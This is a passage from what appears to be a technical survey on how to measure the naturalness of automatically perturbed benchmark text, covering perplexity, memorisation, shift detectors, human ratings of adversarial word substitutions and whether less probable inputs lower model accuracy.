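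A punctuation change that few readers would mind can raise perplexity sharply. In a version of the test without the length filter, removing only the final punctuation mark raised mean perplexity from 169 to 280. A perturbation program that strips the final full stop while swapping a word would therefore make the swap look odder than it is.

### Outliers and averages

Perplexity is an exponential, so a few improbable texts can dominate a mean. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2021) therefore reported medians in *Double Perturbation*. In one example from film reviews, GPT-2's perplexity was 395 for "that's a cheat." and 6,740 for "that proves perfect cheat."

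Suppose a test set has 100 sentences. Editing leaves 99 of them at a perplexity of 170 and raises the other from 395 to 6,740. The mean perplexity rises from 172 to 236, or 37%, while the median stays at 170. Averaging the sentences' mean surprisals instead of their perplexities also reduces the outlier's effect. Its mean surprisal rises by log(6,740/395) ≈ 2.84 nats, which adds 0.028 nats to the average over the set and raises the corresponding perplexity by only about 3%.

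The same problem affects one of Wang and colleagues' own results. When they repeated only the last token of each passage, mean perplexity fell from 412 to 235, and they cite this as evidence that repetition lowers perplexity. But perplexity rose in 70% of the passages. The standard deviation of the original passages' perplexity was 3,546, so a minority of extreme passages must have produced the lower mean. Their results for longer repetitions are more convincing, because perplexity fell in nearly every passage.

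Zhang and colleagues used medians and reported a more moderate change from their own edits. Their program replaced an average of 1.3 words per sentence with words that were likely under a masked language model. They scored the sentences with GPT-2, a different model from the one used to choose the words. In one test, median perplexity rose 25%, from 168 to 210. In a separate check on 100 edited sentences, people's naturalness ratings fell from 3.87 to 3.63 on a five-point scale.

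### Comparing each text with its own original

The probability a language model assigns to a sentence depends on its content as well as how well it is written. Hu and colleagues give the example that GPT-2 assigns a lower probability to the correct "The moons emerge" than to the incorrect "The moon emerge", because people write about one moon far more often than several.

Their model of this explains why comparing matched texts works. Let m be the message that a writer wants to convey. The log probability of a grammatical sentence s is roughly that of its message, and an ungrammatical version s′ with one error also includes the probability of making that error:

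log P(s) ≈ log P(m)

log P(s′) ≈ log P(m) + log ε + log A

Here ε is the small chance that a writer makes an error, and A is a factor that Hu and colleagues treat as constant across pairs. Subtracting the second line from the first cancels out the message and leaves −log ε − log A, so the difference reflects only the error.

If a tester pools all the sentences rather than comparing matched pairs, differences in what the sentences say can outweigh the effect of grammar. Hu and colleagues tried five scores, including raw log probability, its mean and SLOR, with GPT-2 and the much larger Llama-3-70B. They measured separation by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen grammatical sentence scores higher than a randomly chosen ungrammatical one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The mean and SLOR did better than the other scores, but none had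 an AUC above 0.75. Within matched pairs, the models gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability about 80% of the time.

AUC is also a rate of correct comparisons, so 0.75 is closer to 80% than the contrast between "poor" and "good" separation suggests. The pool also included sentence collections that were not in the matched comparison.

Nik Khah (2026), in *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded*, took sentences from the middle of six well-known novels and replaced one word in each with a near-synonym of similar style, such as "cottage" for "house". OLMo-2 1B, a small open model, separated the pooled originals from the pooled edits with an AUC of only 0.63, but it assigned the original a higher probability than its own edit in over 90% of pairs. So even a careful synonym swap nearly always makes a sentence less probable, and a comparison of pooled scores can largely miss this drop.

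Comparing matched sentences does not help if the edit changes the meaning. When BAE replaces "big" with "clean" in a hotel review, the change in surprisal also reflects how often guests mention clean rooms compared with big ones. Hu and colleagues found that the log probabilities of paired sentences were less closely related when the sentences differed more in meaning.

### Surprisal and the strength of an edit

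Some testers want a score for how much an edit should affect the answer, so they can compare edits of equal strength. Le, Kurniawan and Lau (2026), in *Enhancing Assessment of Self-Consistency in LLM Explanations using Perturbation Strength*, tested whether surprisal could serve as that score. They edited multiple-choice questions and the written reasoning steps a model uses to reach its answer. In one example, "Snow is cold, and it can be slippery" became "Snow is warm, and it can be very sticky". A person rated each edit from 0 to 3 by how far it interfered with the original reasoning and shifted support to another answer.

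They compared these ratings with the absolute change in mean surprisal under GPT-2. The correlation was 0.07 for edited questions and −0.28 for edited reasoning steps, so bigger changes in surprisal went with slightly weaker edits to the reasoning. A large language model given the question, the reasoning and the rating guide achieved a correlation of 0.89 for both.

The negative figure came mainly from paraphrases. Paraphrasing every reasoning step had a strength of 0 because it kept the meaning, but it replaced many words and changed surprisal a lot. Taking the absolute value may have contributed, since a paraphrase that makes the text smoother and more predictable then also counts as a large change.

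Le and colleagues' result means that two edits that change surprisal by the same amount may differ greatly in how much they should affect the answer. It does not show that surprisal fails to measure naturalness, because Le and colleagues did not ask anyone to rate naturalness.

### Memorised originals

A reference model that saw the benchmark during training may give the original items a high probability because it has memorised them. Editing an item breaks the memorised string, so the item appears to lose more naturalness than it has. Suppose a model that had never seen a question gave it a mean surprisal of 3.0 nats and its edited version 3.4. A model that had memorised the question might give the original 2.0 and the edit 2.8, with the edit also scoring lower because most of the familiar words remain. The measured gap would double from 0.4 to 0.8 nats, and a tester would attribute too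 much of any drop in accuracy to odd wording.

Nik Khah's study tests whether memorisation causes the gap between original and edited sentences. It uses the OLMo-2 models because their training data is public and an index gives the exact number of times each sentence occurs in it. If memorisation caused the gap, the gap should grow with the number of copies. The median gap was about 0.4 nats per token, which makes the edited sentence's perplexity about 1.5 times as high as the original's. In the models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, the gap did not grow between 1 copy and 999. With 13 billion parameters, it rose from 0.33 nats for sentences with 1 to 9 copies to 0.57 for those with 100 to 999, but the uncertainty ranges overlapped. For sentences with 1 to 999 copies, most of the gap therefore seems to come from the author having chosen a better word.

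In a separate test, Nik Khah ran the same 747 sentences through OLMo-2 and through Pythia, a model family with different public training data. Within each novel, a sentence tended to be relatively easier for the family whose training data contained more copies of it. But the rank correlation was only −0.08 for the models with about 7 billion parameters, and copy counts explained less than 1% of the variance.

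Memorisation may matter more above about a thousand copies. For twelve famous lines with a median of 1,192 copies, the gap was 0.55 nats in the smallest model, 0.79 in the middle one and 0.93 in the largest, the last equivalent to a perplexity ratio of 2.5. Memorisation is known to increase with model size, which could explain why the gap grows. Famous lines may also have better-chosen words, but that alone would not easily explain the growth.

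Few benchmark questions are likely to have as many copies as the opening line of a famous novel. But the counts include only exact matches, so they miss reformatted copies. The largest model in the study is also small by current standards. A tester who uses a much larger reference model cannot assume a few hundred copies are harmless.

An older reference model avoids the memorisation problem for newer benchmarks. GPT-2 dates from 2019, so it cannot have memorised questions first written in 2024, though its probabilities also reflect the older web text it was trained on. Another option is to compare the perturbed item with a control edit of the same item. Neither is the original string, so memorisation should affect the two scores much more equally.

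### From single texts to whole sets

Scoring texts one at a time can miss a shift in the whole set, for example when many texts repeat the wording of one template. The simplest way to look for such shifts is to compare the distribution of one feature, such as text length, word frequency or perplexity, between the original and perturbed sets.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test does this by finding the largest gap between two cumulative distributions:

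D = max |F₁(x) − F₂(x)|

F₁(x) is the share of values in the original set that are at or below x, and F₂(x) is the same share for the perturbed set. For two large, independent samples of n values each, D is significant at the 5% level if it exceeds about 1.36 × √(2/n), which is 0.136 for n = 200 and 0.061 for n = 1,000. Długosz and colleagues found a D of 0.12 for the integers in GSM-Symbolic, which would be significant with 1,000 values in each set but not with 200.

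The test does not match each edited text to its original, so it can miss a small but consistent change. Suppose 200 texts have perplexities spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 100 to 1,000, and editing raises each perplexity by 7%. D is about 0.03, far below the threshold, even though every text has become less predictable. The usual threshold also assumes independent samples, and an edited text is not independent of its original. A paired comparison is better for deciding whether edits changed a feature, while D describes how far apart the two collections are as a whole.

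A classifier can search many features at once for differences between original and perturbed items. The tester trains it on part of the data to tell the two apart, then tests it on the rest. Both versions of an item should go into the same part, or words specific to that item will distort the result. Accuracy near 50% on equal numbers of each means this classifier found no difference, though a stronger one might. A simple classifier that uses word counts can show which words reveal the edits, but it cannot detect changes in word order.

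Such a classifier can be very sensitive. In *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, a classifier that used only word counts separated film-review sentences from Yelp reviews with an AUC of 0.998, but the shift between them did not lower a sentiment model's accuracy.

### Background shift and semantic shift

The same 2021 paper formally defines background features as those whose distribution does not depend on the correct label, such as a film's genre, and semantic features as those whose distribution does, such as words of praise. A *background shift* mainly changes background features, and a *semantic shift* mainly changes semantic features. The purest example of a semantic shift is a test set with classes that never appeared in training.

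The paper compared two ways of detecting individual texts from a shifted collection. A density-based detector flags texts that have high perplexity under a language model, here GPT-2 with further training on the original data. A calibration-based detector flags texts on which the classifier has low confidence in its answer. Perplexity depends on every feature of the text. In theory, confidence depends only on features that help to predict the label, so background features should hardly affect it.

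The table gives each detector's AUC for five of the paper's comparisons, where 0.5 is chance. The last column gives the AUC of a word-count classifier that, unlike the two detectors, was trained on examples from both collections.

| Original data | New data | Main shift | Perplexity | Confidence | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences (SST-2) | Yelp reviews | Background | 0.987 | 0.575 | 0.998 |
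| Image captions (SNLI) | Entailment pairs from another source (RTE) | Background | 0.946 | 0.787 | 0.998 |
| Entailment pairs from several genres (MNLI) | RTE | Background | 0.680 | 0.765 | 0.967 |
| News on five topics | News on 36 other topics | Semantic | 0.602 | 0.789 | 0.720 |
| Four classes of Wikipedia text | The other ten classes | Semantic | 0.754 | 0.888 | 0.996 |

Perplexity did better than confidence on every background shift in sentiment and entailment data except the one from MNLI to RTE, while confidence did better on both semantic shifts. On the news data, confidence also did better than the classifier trained on both collections, which the paper presents as an estimate of the best possible result. A simple classifier is therefore not a reliable upper limit.

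A valid perturbation keeps the label and often changes style or wording, so it would mainly be a background shift, for which perplexity would be the better measure. But many perturbation programs target the words that most affect the classifier's answer, and those words are often semantic features. Confidence is also an awkward measure of naturalness in a perturbation test because it comes from the model under test. If an edit lowers that model's confidence, the drop may be part of the same failure that the test is meant to explain.

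Both detectors generally failed on challenge sets, which researchers build to expose a model's weaknesses. These sets are therefore closer to perturbed benchmarks than Yelp reviews are. The classifier could be highly confident on these items because it relied on misleading cues. Some items also repeated phrases, which lowered their perplexity, as in Wang and colleagues' experiment. The detectors used models from 2019, but the effect of repetition follows from how perplexity works. A weak detection score therefore does not show that a perturbed set resembles the original.

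### What to report

A paper that measures naturalness should score each perturbed item against its own original and report the median of those differences, which can differ from the difference between the two medians. If three items go from perplexities of 100, 200 and 300 to 210, 220 and 190, respectively, the median perplexity rises by 10, but the median change is an increase of 20. The spread of the differences also matters, since a median near zero can hide large changes in both directions.

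A paper should name the reference model and its version, because another model can give the same text more than twice the perplexity. It should also report the length of the texts in tokens before and after editing, because otherwise a reader cannot tell whether a 7% rise comes from one very odd word in a long passage or a slight change in a short one. For edits that change the number of tokens, it should report the changes in both total surprisal and mean surprisal per token.

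A result might then read: "Under GPT-2 large, the median change in mean surprisal was +0.31 nats per token (middle half of items: +0.12 to +0.58), and the median length was 42 tokens before editing and 43 after." A reader can work out from this that perplexity rose by about 36% for the typical item and that more than three-quarters of the items became less predictable.

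## What human readers notice in perturbed text

A reference model's score only estimates how odd a text would seem to a person. Several research groups have asked people directly, and their results depend heavily on what they asked.

### What raters are asked

Grammar, clarity, naturalness and suspicion of a machine are separate questions when readers judge perturbed text. "The staff were amicable and the room was sizeable" is grammatical and clear, but a reader would probably mark it down for naturalness. "The staff wrre friendly and the rooom was big" has two spelling errors, but a reader might well not suspect that a computer had altered it, because people make typos. Many studies also check whether an edit kept the meaning, which has more to do with validity than with naturalness.

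The wording of the question also affects how people judge perturbed text. Morris and colleagues argue that people may call two texts "similar" because they differ by only a few words, even if those words change the meaning, so they asked whether the changes preserved the meaning. However, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, found in a trial run that many online workers agreed that replacing "good" with "bad" preserves the meaning. The workers had apparently judged whether both words fit the same sentence, so the researchers added a note to correct this misunderstanding.

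In *A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, Meng and Wattenhofer (2020) had workers rate the similarity of two identical copies of a text, which gives the score to expect when nothing has changed. They suspect that workers find it hard to tell whether two film reviews are identical because the reviews are long.

### How often readers suspect an edit

Morris and colleagues mixed sentences from film reviews with versions edited by TextFooler and asked judges which ones a computer had altered. The judges were right 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Dyrmishi and colleagues showed each reader five altered and five untouched reviews of at most 50 words, never two versions of the same review. Across the nine programs used to alter the reviews, readers suspected 60.3% of the altered reviews and 21.4% of the untouched ones. At those rates,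 readers would be right 69.5% of the time on an even mix, almost the same as in the earlier study.

*Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans* (Tonni, Faustini and Dras, 2025) replaced the yes-or-no question with a scale from 1 (very confident that a person wrote the text and no computer altered it) to 5 (very confident that a computer altered it). The study used 603 film-review sentences, each with an untouched version and four altered ones. The mean score was 2.05 for untouched sentences, 2.24 for those altered by TextFooler, 2.55 for those altered by a program that makes typing errors, and 2.68 for those altered by BAE. Even the group rated most suspicious had a mean below the scale's midpoint of 3, on the human side.

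Comparing these scores with yes-or-no answers requires a cut-off. Raters suspected 27% of altered sentences if only scores of 4 and 5 count as suspicion, and 71% if every score above 1 counts. Tonni and colleagues note that the higher figure is closer to the 60.3% in the earlier study by Dyrmishi and colleagues, but the second cut-off also flags 61% of untouched sentences. The gap between altered and untouched text is about 10 points with either cut-off, compared with 39 points in the earlier study.

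| Study | Program | Altered text suspected | Untouched text suspected | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | TextFooler | not separate | not separate | 38 |
| Dyrmishi and colleagues | TextFooler | 61.5% | 21.4% | 40 |
| Dyrmishi and colleagues | BAE | 50.6% | 21.4% | 29 |
| Tonni and colleagues, scores 4–5 | TextFooler | 21% | 17% | 4 |
| Tonni and colleagues, scores 4–5 | BAE | 35% | 17% | 18 |

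(The first gap follows from the judges' accuracy, since 69.2% correct on an even mix implies a gap of 2 × 69.2 − 100 = 38.4 points.)

Readers clearly noticed TextFooler's edits in two studies but hardly noticed them in the third. The source texts are probably not the reason, because Morris and colleagues used the same collection of film reviews as Tonni and colleagues. The high share of altered sentences in the 2025 study, four in five, may have contributed, since readers who see mostly odd text may stop finding it odd. In a smaller follow-up, the researchers told raters that most sentences were altered. The mean score rose from 2.42 to 2.64 for altered sentences and from 2.05 to 2.42 for untouched ones, so raters became more suspicious but no better at telling the two apart. The order of BAE and TextFooler also differs between the studies, and Tonni and colleagues could not say why.

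Individual raters often disagree. Three people rated each of 315 sentences in the 2025 study, and all three gave the same score to only 43. For 23 sentences, one rater chose 1 and another chose 5. In *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), software engineers rating edited programming prompts agreed less about naturalness (0.36) than about meaning (0.52), on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Some human writing is also odd before anyone alters it. In the data from Morris and colleagues, half of the ten judges thought a computer had altered an untouched sentence about a "formula family tearjerker told with a heavy irish brogue". The rate at which raters suspect that text was altered is therefore hard to interpret without the same raters' rate for untouched text.

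### What makes a text look altered

Clarity had the strongest link with suspicion in the study by Dyrmishi and colleagues. Readers suspected 86.8% of the altered texts whose meaning they rated "not clear" and 25.5% of those they rated "very clear", close to the 21.4% for unaltered reviews. They were also more suspicious of texts with more altered words, but the number of altered words had no measurable effect on whether they gave the correct label. In the texts they suspected, readers picked out 45.3% of the altered words.

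The paper's conclusion that grammatical errors do not make a text look altered probably rests on a mistake. The questionnaire asked "Does the text respect grammar rules?", so "yes" should mean that the reader saw no errors, but the paper's analysis is based on the opposite reading. Readers suspected 44.6% of altered texts when they answered "yes" and 73.0% when they answered "no".

Other figures in the paper also suggest that the analysis reversed one set of answers. When readers saw edited texts alone, the program BERT-Attack had the lowest reported error rate, 23.7%, and CLARE had the highest, 53.8%. When readers saw the originals alongside, BERT-Attack had the highest rate of added errors, 55.4%, and CLARE had the lowest, 16.4%. Across all nine programs, the correlation between the two rates is about −0.9, which is hard to explain without such a reversal. If the analysis did reverse the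 answers, readers were much more suspicious of ungrammatical texts, as one would expect.

A study with human editors also suggests that grammar matters. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) collected the edits used in the earlier comparison of human and machine word choices. Online workers and four programs edited the same 170 film reviews, and the workers were told to keep the meaning and grammar intact. Other people then rated each version for sentiment and naturalness on five-point scales, with about 3.5 raters per text.

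| Who or what made the edits | Successful edits that kept the sentiment | Fall in naturalness, successful edits | Fall in naturalness, all edits | Texts with more grammar errors than the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 58% | 0.50 | 0.27 | 34.7% |
| Genetic | 86% | −0.16 | 0.32 | 37.1% |
| TextFooler | 93% | 0.67 | 0.68 | 56.5% |
| BAE | 82% | 0.20 | 0.89 | 92.4% |
| SememePSO | 82% | 0.17 | 0.17 | 22.4% |

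Both naturalness columns cover only edits that kept the sentiment. The last column shows grammar errors found by an automatic checker. The sources of edits rank in the same order on grammar errors as on loss of naturalness over all edits, but five rows are not much evidence.

People's edits were not significantly more natural than the programs', except in a comparison with BAE's unsuccessful attempts. This is surprising because people chose much more common words. Swapping single words may make a review awkward whoever does it, or the ratings may have been too noisy to show a difference. The changes in naturalness varied widely from text to text, with standard deviations of about 1.3 points.

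BAE's unsuccessful edits lowered naturalness by 1.30 points, compared with 0.20 for its successful ones. The program stops as soon as the classifier makes a mistake, so its unsuccessful edits replace a larger share of words on average (9.6% versus 4.0%). A study that rates only successful edits can therefore make a program's output look more natural than it is.

### Keeping the meaning and keeping the label

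An edit can change a sentence's meaning without changing the correct label for the text. In one review from the 2021 study, TextFooler replaced "dullest" with "neatest" in "one of the dullest movies i ve ever seen". The classifier changed its label to positive, but readers of the full review still gave it the lowest possible sentiment score because the rest was plainly negative.

Perturbed text does much worse in studies where readers judge its meaning than in studies where they label it. Morris and colleagues asked readers whether edits preserved the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and set 4 as the minimum for an acceptable program. The two synonym programs they tested, TextFooler and GeneticAttack, averaged 3.28 and 2.70. In the study by Dyrmishi and colleagues, however, readers gave 85.9% of TextFooler's texts the same label as the dataset did, close to the 88.8%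 for untouched reviews.

Hauser and colleagues made the boldest claim about meaning, that between 96% and 99% of successful attacks on BERT fail to preserve it. They did not ask anyone to judge a complete attack. Workers saw 100 single-word substitutions from each of four programs, with a few words of context on either side, and rated on a seven-point scale whether each one preserved the meaning. A substitution counted as valid if its average rating was at least 5, "somewhat agree". The researchers then estimated the share of attacks in which every substitution is valid:

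P(valid attack) = Σ p(i) × qⁱ

Here p(i) is the share of successful attacks that replace i words, and q is the share of substitutions that workers accepted. For TextFooler, q was about 0.24, so an attack that replaces one word has a 24% chance of being valid, which falls to 5.8% for two words and 1.4% for three.

| Program | Single substitutions that keep the meaning | Attacks that keep the meaning (estimate) | Texts that keep the label, from Dyrmishi and colleagues |
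|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 24% | about 4% | 85.9% |
| PWWS | 13% | slightly under 4% | 74.8% |
| BERT-Attack | 7% | under 2% | 71.1% |
| BAE | 3% | about 1% | 55.4% |

The formula treats the substitutions in a text as independent. Hauser and colleagues think this makes the estimate too high, partly because readers are less likely to accept several changes at once. But the estimate could also be too low, because acceptable substitutions may cluster in texts that are easier to edit. If every attack replaced two words and the acceptable substitutions always occurred together, the share of TextFooler's attacks that preserve the meaning would rise from 5.8% to 24%, so most would still change it.

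The larger problem is that a perturbation test only needs the original label to stay correct. The last two columns of the table come from different texts, so they are not exactly comparable, but this is unlikely to explain a gap between 4% and 86%. The 96% to 99% is therefore not the share of attacks that make the label wrong.

The workers also did not rate naturalness, so the figure does not measure it. The paper's only direct evidence about naturalness is a count showing that most of the programs substituted words that were far rarer in the training data than the originals.

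### Whether BERT is robust

The paper's title says that BERT is robust, while its abstract claims more mildly that it is "a lot more robust than research on attacks suggests". The human ratings alone support neither claim very well. An attack that changes a text's meaning is poor evidence of weakness, but it isn't evidence of robustness either. The attack programs also stop at their first success, so they may have stopped at an invalid edit before trying a valid one that would have worked too.

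Limiting the programs to closer substitutes gives better evidence. Morris and colleagues used human ratings to set stricter limits on word and sentence similarity, raising the minimum word similarity from 0.5 to 0.9, and added a grammar check. With these changes, TextFooler's average meaning ratings were between 3.94 and 4.18 on three datasets, and judges picked out its altered sentences with 58.8% accuracy, down from 69.2%. The next table shows how often the stricter program succeeded against BERT, and what happened when the researchers removed the new rules one at a time.

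| Dataset | Original TextFooler | All stricter rules | Without grammar check | Without sentence rule | Without word rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb reviews | 85.0% | 13.9% | 15.0% | 45.0% | 87.1% |
| Yelp reviews | 93.2% | 5.3% | 5.8% | 22.9% | 74.6% |
| Film-review sentences | 86.6% | 10.6% | 11.6% | 28.7% | 52.9% |
| SNLI (entailment) | 94.5% | 7.2% | 9.0% | 31.2% | 69.8% |
| MNLI (entailment) | 95.1% | 14.8% | 15.4% | 44.4% | 82.7% |

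Removing the grammar check raised the success rate by less than 2 points, whereas removing the word rule raised it by at least 42 points. The limits on similarity therefore caused most of the fall in success. Grammar may still be important, because the checker misses many errors and the other rules may already block some ungrammatical substitutes.

Hauser and colleagues found a flaw in how TextFooler enforces sentence similarity. It compares each new version with the previous version instead of the original, so a text can drift a little further with every swap. Comparing with the original cut the success rate from 85.0% to 25.0% on news articles and from 90.5% to 49.2% on Yelp reviews. Raising the minimum similarity to 0.8 for words and 0.90 for sentences cut it further, to 7.5% and 11.1%. (These figures are for BERT without the extra training on edited text that the paper also tests.)

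The milder claim therefore holds up. Most of the original success depended on substitutes that readers would not accept as equivalent. But in both studies the stricter programs still misled BERT on roughly 5% to 15% of texts, and readers in the study by Morris and colleagues judged on average that those edits kept the meaning, or came very close to judging so. That rate may understate BERT's weakness, because strict limits exclude some good substitutes. Hauser and colleagues make this point, noting that workers accepted some substitutions that fall below the limits Morris and colleagues chose. Programs that only swap synonyms also do not test whether BERT withstands other rewordings.

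BERT dates from 2018, so these success rates don't reliably predict how current models would perform. Measured success rates still depend on the rules for acceptable edits, though, and changing those rules can shift the rate by 80 percentage points for the same model.

### Ratings and perplexity

Few studies report both human ratings and perplexity for the same edits. Zhang and colleagues' word substitutions, described in the previous section, moved both measures in the expected direction, but the two averages cannot show whether the sentences with higher perplexity were also the ones people rated as less natural.

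Perplexity and human readers probably disagree most about typos. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) gives GPT-2's perplexity for three short sentences: 137 for "This film is good", 237 for "This film is bad" and 1,045 for "This film is goodd". The paper uses these scores to warn against perplexity as a test of whether readers will notice an edit. The low score for "bad" is reasonable for a measure of naturalness, because the sentence is natural and only its validity is in question. The score for "goodd" is more of a problem, since one doubled letter makes perplexity almost eight times as high. Tonni and colleagues' raters reacted more mildly to typing errors. These errors raised the mean suspicion score by half a point on a five-point scale, which left it below the score for BAE's real-word substitutions.

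Measures of similarity to the original text are also poor predictors of readers' suspicion. Tonni and colleagues compared readers' suspicion scores with eleven such measures and found correlations from −0.14 to 0.02. Their best predictor, which combined a language model's analysis of the text with other features, reached 0.52. One of those features was GPT-4's own suspicion score, which was better at detecting altered text than at predicting what people would suspect. For example, GPT-4 gave an unaltered sentence a score of 4 because it contained the phrase "yawning with admiration".

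### Edits made by current language models

Recent studies of machine rewording mostly test whether the meaning is preserved, and the results are much better than for synonym programs. In *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026), five annotators judged whether 1,072 pairs of questions asked exactly the same thing. Their answers matched those of an automatic check for 96.9% to 98.0% of pairs, depending on the benchmark. Romanou and colleagues had three people rate each paraphrase in a sample from GPT-4o on a five-point scale, and about 98% of the ratings were 4 or 5. GPT-4o's own ratings agreed fairly well with the human ones, at 0.68 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, though it was rating paraphrases it had written.

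Language models can also imitate expert editors. For *Can We Trust the Judges?* (2026), a human expert and a language model each wrote versions of 20 answers with increasing amounts of error. When evaluators compared the flawed versions without knowing their source, 82.5% of the comparisons were ties, though a tie could also mean that an evaluator was unsure. These edits deliberately make an answer wrong, so they are not perturbations in the sense used here.

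Evidence on naturalness is thinner and less consistent. *Q-FAKER* (2025) reports that four raters found its language-model-generated attacks more natural than those of earlier methods, but these attacks could still be less natural than the original text.

*Generating Adversarial Texts for Machine Translation via GRPO* (2026) compared rewrites with their originals. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train a model to rewrite sentences so that translation systems would handle them badly. Ten people rated, from 1 to 100, how likely it was that a person would write each text. Automatic scores from a language model were as good for the rewrites as for the originals, or slightly better, but the human raters found the rewrites somewhat less natural and less grammatical.

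That question may suit current models better than asking whether a computer altered the text. In the older studies, a strange word usually revealed that a text had been altered. A reader today may also suspect a text because it is too polished, like the rewritten personal stories described earlier, so a high suspicion rate no longer shows that the wording is clumsy.

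## Whether models do worse because the input is less probable

Automatic edits usually make a text less probable under a language model. This lower probability can explain a drop in accuracy only if models do worse on improbable text even when its meaning and the task stay the same.

If a model's accuracy falls along with the probability it assigns to a question, the likely reason is that it had little similar text in training. The same network produces both the probability and the answer, but it does not compute the answer from the probability. Low probability can also be a sign of other problems, such as a word whose meaning the model never learned or a typo that hides which word the writer meant.

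Good evidence for the hypothesis would show that accuracy falls as surprisal rises across several wordings of the same question, and that different kinds of edit lower accuracy by about the same amount when they raise surprisal equally. If typos lower accuracy far more than equally surprising synonyms do, something other than improbability must be causing part of the drop.

### Prompts with low perplexity

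An early study varied the instructions rather than the test items. *Demystifying Prompts in Language Models via Perplexity Estimation* (Gonen, Iyer and colleagues, 2022) tested whether prompts with lower perplexity work better. On one task, sorting AG News articles by topic, OPT 175B scored 40.9% with the instruction "What is this piece of news regarding?" and 71.2% with "What is the most accurate label for this news article?"

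To get more prompts, they had GPT-3 paraphrase their handwritten ones, then translated the results into other languages and back. This gave them 94 to 178 prompts per task. They combined each prompt with 1,000 items, averaged the perplexities, and correlated each prompt's average with its accuracy. A negative correlation means more predictable prompts did better.

| Task | OPT 175B | Bloom 176B |
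|---|---|---|
| News topics (AG News) | −0.77 | −0.44 |
| Encyclopedia topics (DBpedia) | −0.51 | −0.35 |
| Emotions | −0.30 | −0.48 |
| News topics (Newspop) | −0.20 | −0.59 |
| Grammaticality (CoLA) | −0.04 | −0.25 |
| Film reviews (IMDb) | 0.14 | −0.08 |
| Offensive tweets | 0.18 | −0.20 |

Most of the correlations are negative, but several are close to zero and two have the wrong sign. Prompt length does not explain the pattern, since it was only weakly related to performance.

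A correlation across prompts cannot separate the effect of perplexity from the effects of other differences between prompts. In the AG News example, the word "label" may help because the prompt goes on to list the possible labels. In the task of translating single words, prompts with quotation marks around the words had lower perplexity and also gave the correct translation a higher probability. Across all prompts, the correlation for OPT was between −0.44 and −0.48 in every language. Among the prompts with quotation marks, it was only −0.28 to −0.38, so part of the overall correlation came from punctuation.

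On average, OPT and Bloom shared 7.1 of their ten lowest-perplexity prompts but only 3.1 of their ten most accurate ones, which suggests that perplexity alone does not determine how well a prompt works. Choosing the three prompts with the lowest perplexity beat the handwritten prompts on average, by 1.8 points with OPT and 2.3 with Bloom, but it lowered Bloom's accuracy on AG News by 12.5 points.

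We can infer little about perturbed test items from these results, because Gonen and colleagues used the same 1,000 items with every prompt. Odd wording in an instruction may hurt performance in ways that odd wording in a test item, such as a hotel review, does not.

### The probability of the question and of the answer

A model's accuracy can also depend on the probability of the text it has to write. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 to decode sentences in rot-13, a cipher that moves each letter 13 places through the alphabet. It succeeded 51% of the time when the decoded sentence was probable and 13% when it was improbable. The input was scrambled letters in both cases, so this result concerns the probability of the output.

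A model that is uncertain about the next token tends to produce common wording. In one example, GPT-4 had to decode a sentence in which each letter had been shifted by 12 places, a less common shift. It returned "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet" instead of the correct answer, a remark about something not planned from the beginning.

To vary the probability of the input, McCoy and colleagues reversed the task and asked for plain sentences to be encoded in rot-13. GPT-4 was right for 21% of the probable sentences, 10% of a middle group and 11% of the improbable ones. The difference is statistically significant, but the coded form of a common sentence may also be more common online, so the outputs probably differed in probability too. Input probability had no significant effect on GPT-4 when it reversed word order, converted sentences into Pig Latin or formed acronyms. In counting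 tasks, the effects were small and went in both directions. GPT-4 counted common words slightly better than rare ones, but emojis slightly better than letters.

The probability of the input had a large effect on only one task. When asked for the birthdays of public figures, GPT-4 was right for 99% of the people mentioned most often online and 23% of those mentioned least. But changing the name also changes which fact the model needs, and a model that never learned a person's birthday can't give it however the tester words the question. A synonym program could cause the same kind of error by choosing a word that the model hasn't learned.

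McCoy and colleagues had predicted that the probability of the input would affect performance less than the probability of the output. They reasoned that models can often generalise to new inputs, so a rare input should matter mainly when the answer depends on experience with that particular input. The probability of the output can matter whenever the model is uncertain.

A perturbation can change the correct answer as well as the input, depending on the task. Swapping a synonym into a multiple-choice question leaves the correct answer letter the same, so only the input becomes less probable. In translation, a rarer source word often needs a rarer word in the translation, so the correct answer becomes less probable too.

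### Paraphrases with common and rare words

Lu, Z.L. and colleagues (2026), in *Adam's Law*, compared pairs of paraphrases that differ in how common their words are. They claim that models do better with the more common wording when the meaning is the same. Their score for a sentence x of K words is the geometric mean of the words' frequencies:

sfreq(x) = [wfreq(x₁) × wfreq(x₂) × … × wfreq(x_K)]^(1/K)

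Here wfreq is the frequency of a word in large public collections of text. If a program replaces one word of a ten-word review with a word that is 67 times rarer, the score falls by a factor of 67^(1/10), or about 1.5. Word order does not affect the score. The logarithm of this score is the average unigram log probability that SLOR subtracts. In an optional step, Lu and colleagues adjust the frequencies using text that the tested model generates.

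Lu and colleagues took English text from four benchmarks, including GSM8K (school arithmetic problems) and FLORES-200 (sentences for translation). GPT-4o-mini wrote 20 versions of each text, ten with simpler, more common words and ten with rarer, more complex ones. The researchers selected the versions with the highest and lowest scores, and three annotators compared both with the original. They kept an item only if every annotator was sure that all three texts meant the same. This left 738 of 1,319 arithmetic problems and 526 of 1,012 translation sentences, though the paper's tables give slightly different counts.

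The next table shows accuracy with the rare wording, followed by accuracy with the common wording.

| Task | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 63.6% → 71.5% | 60.7% → 68.7% | 80.5% → 88.8% | 60.0% → 69.0% |
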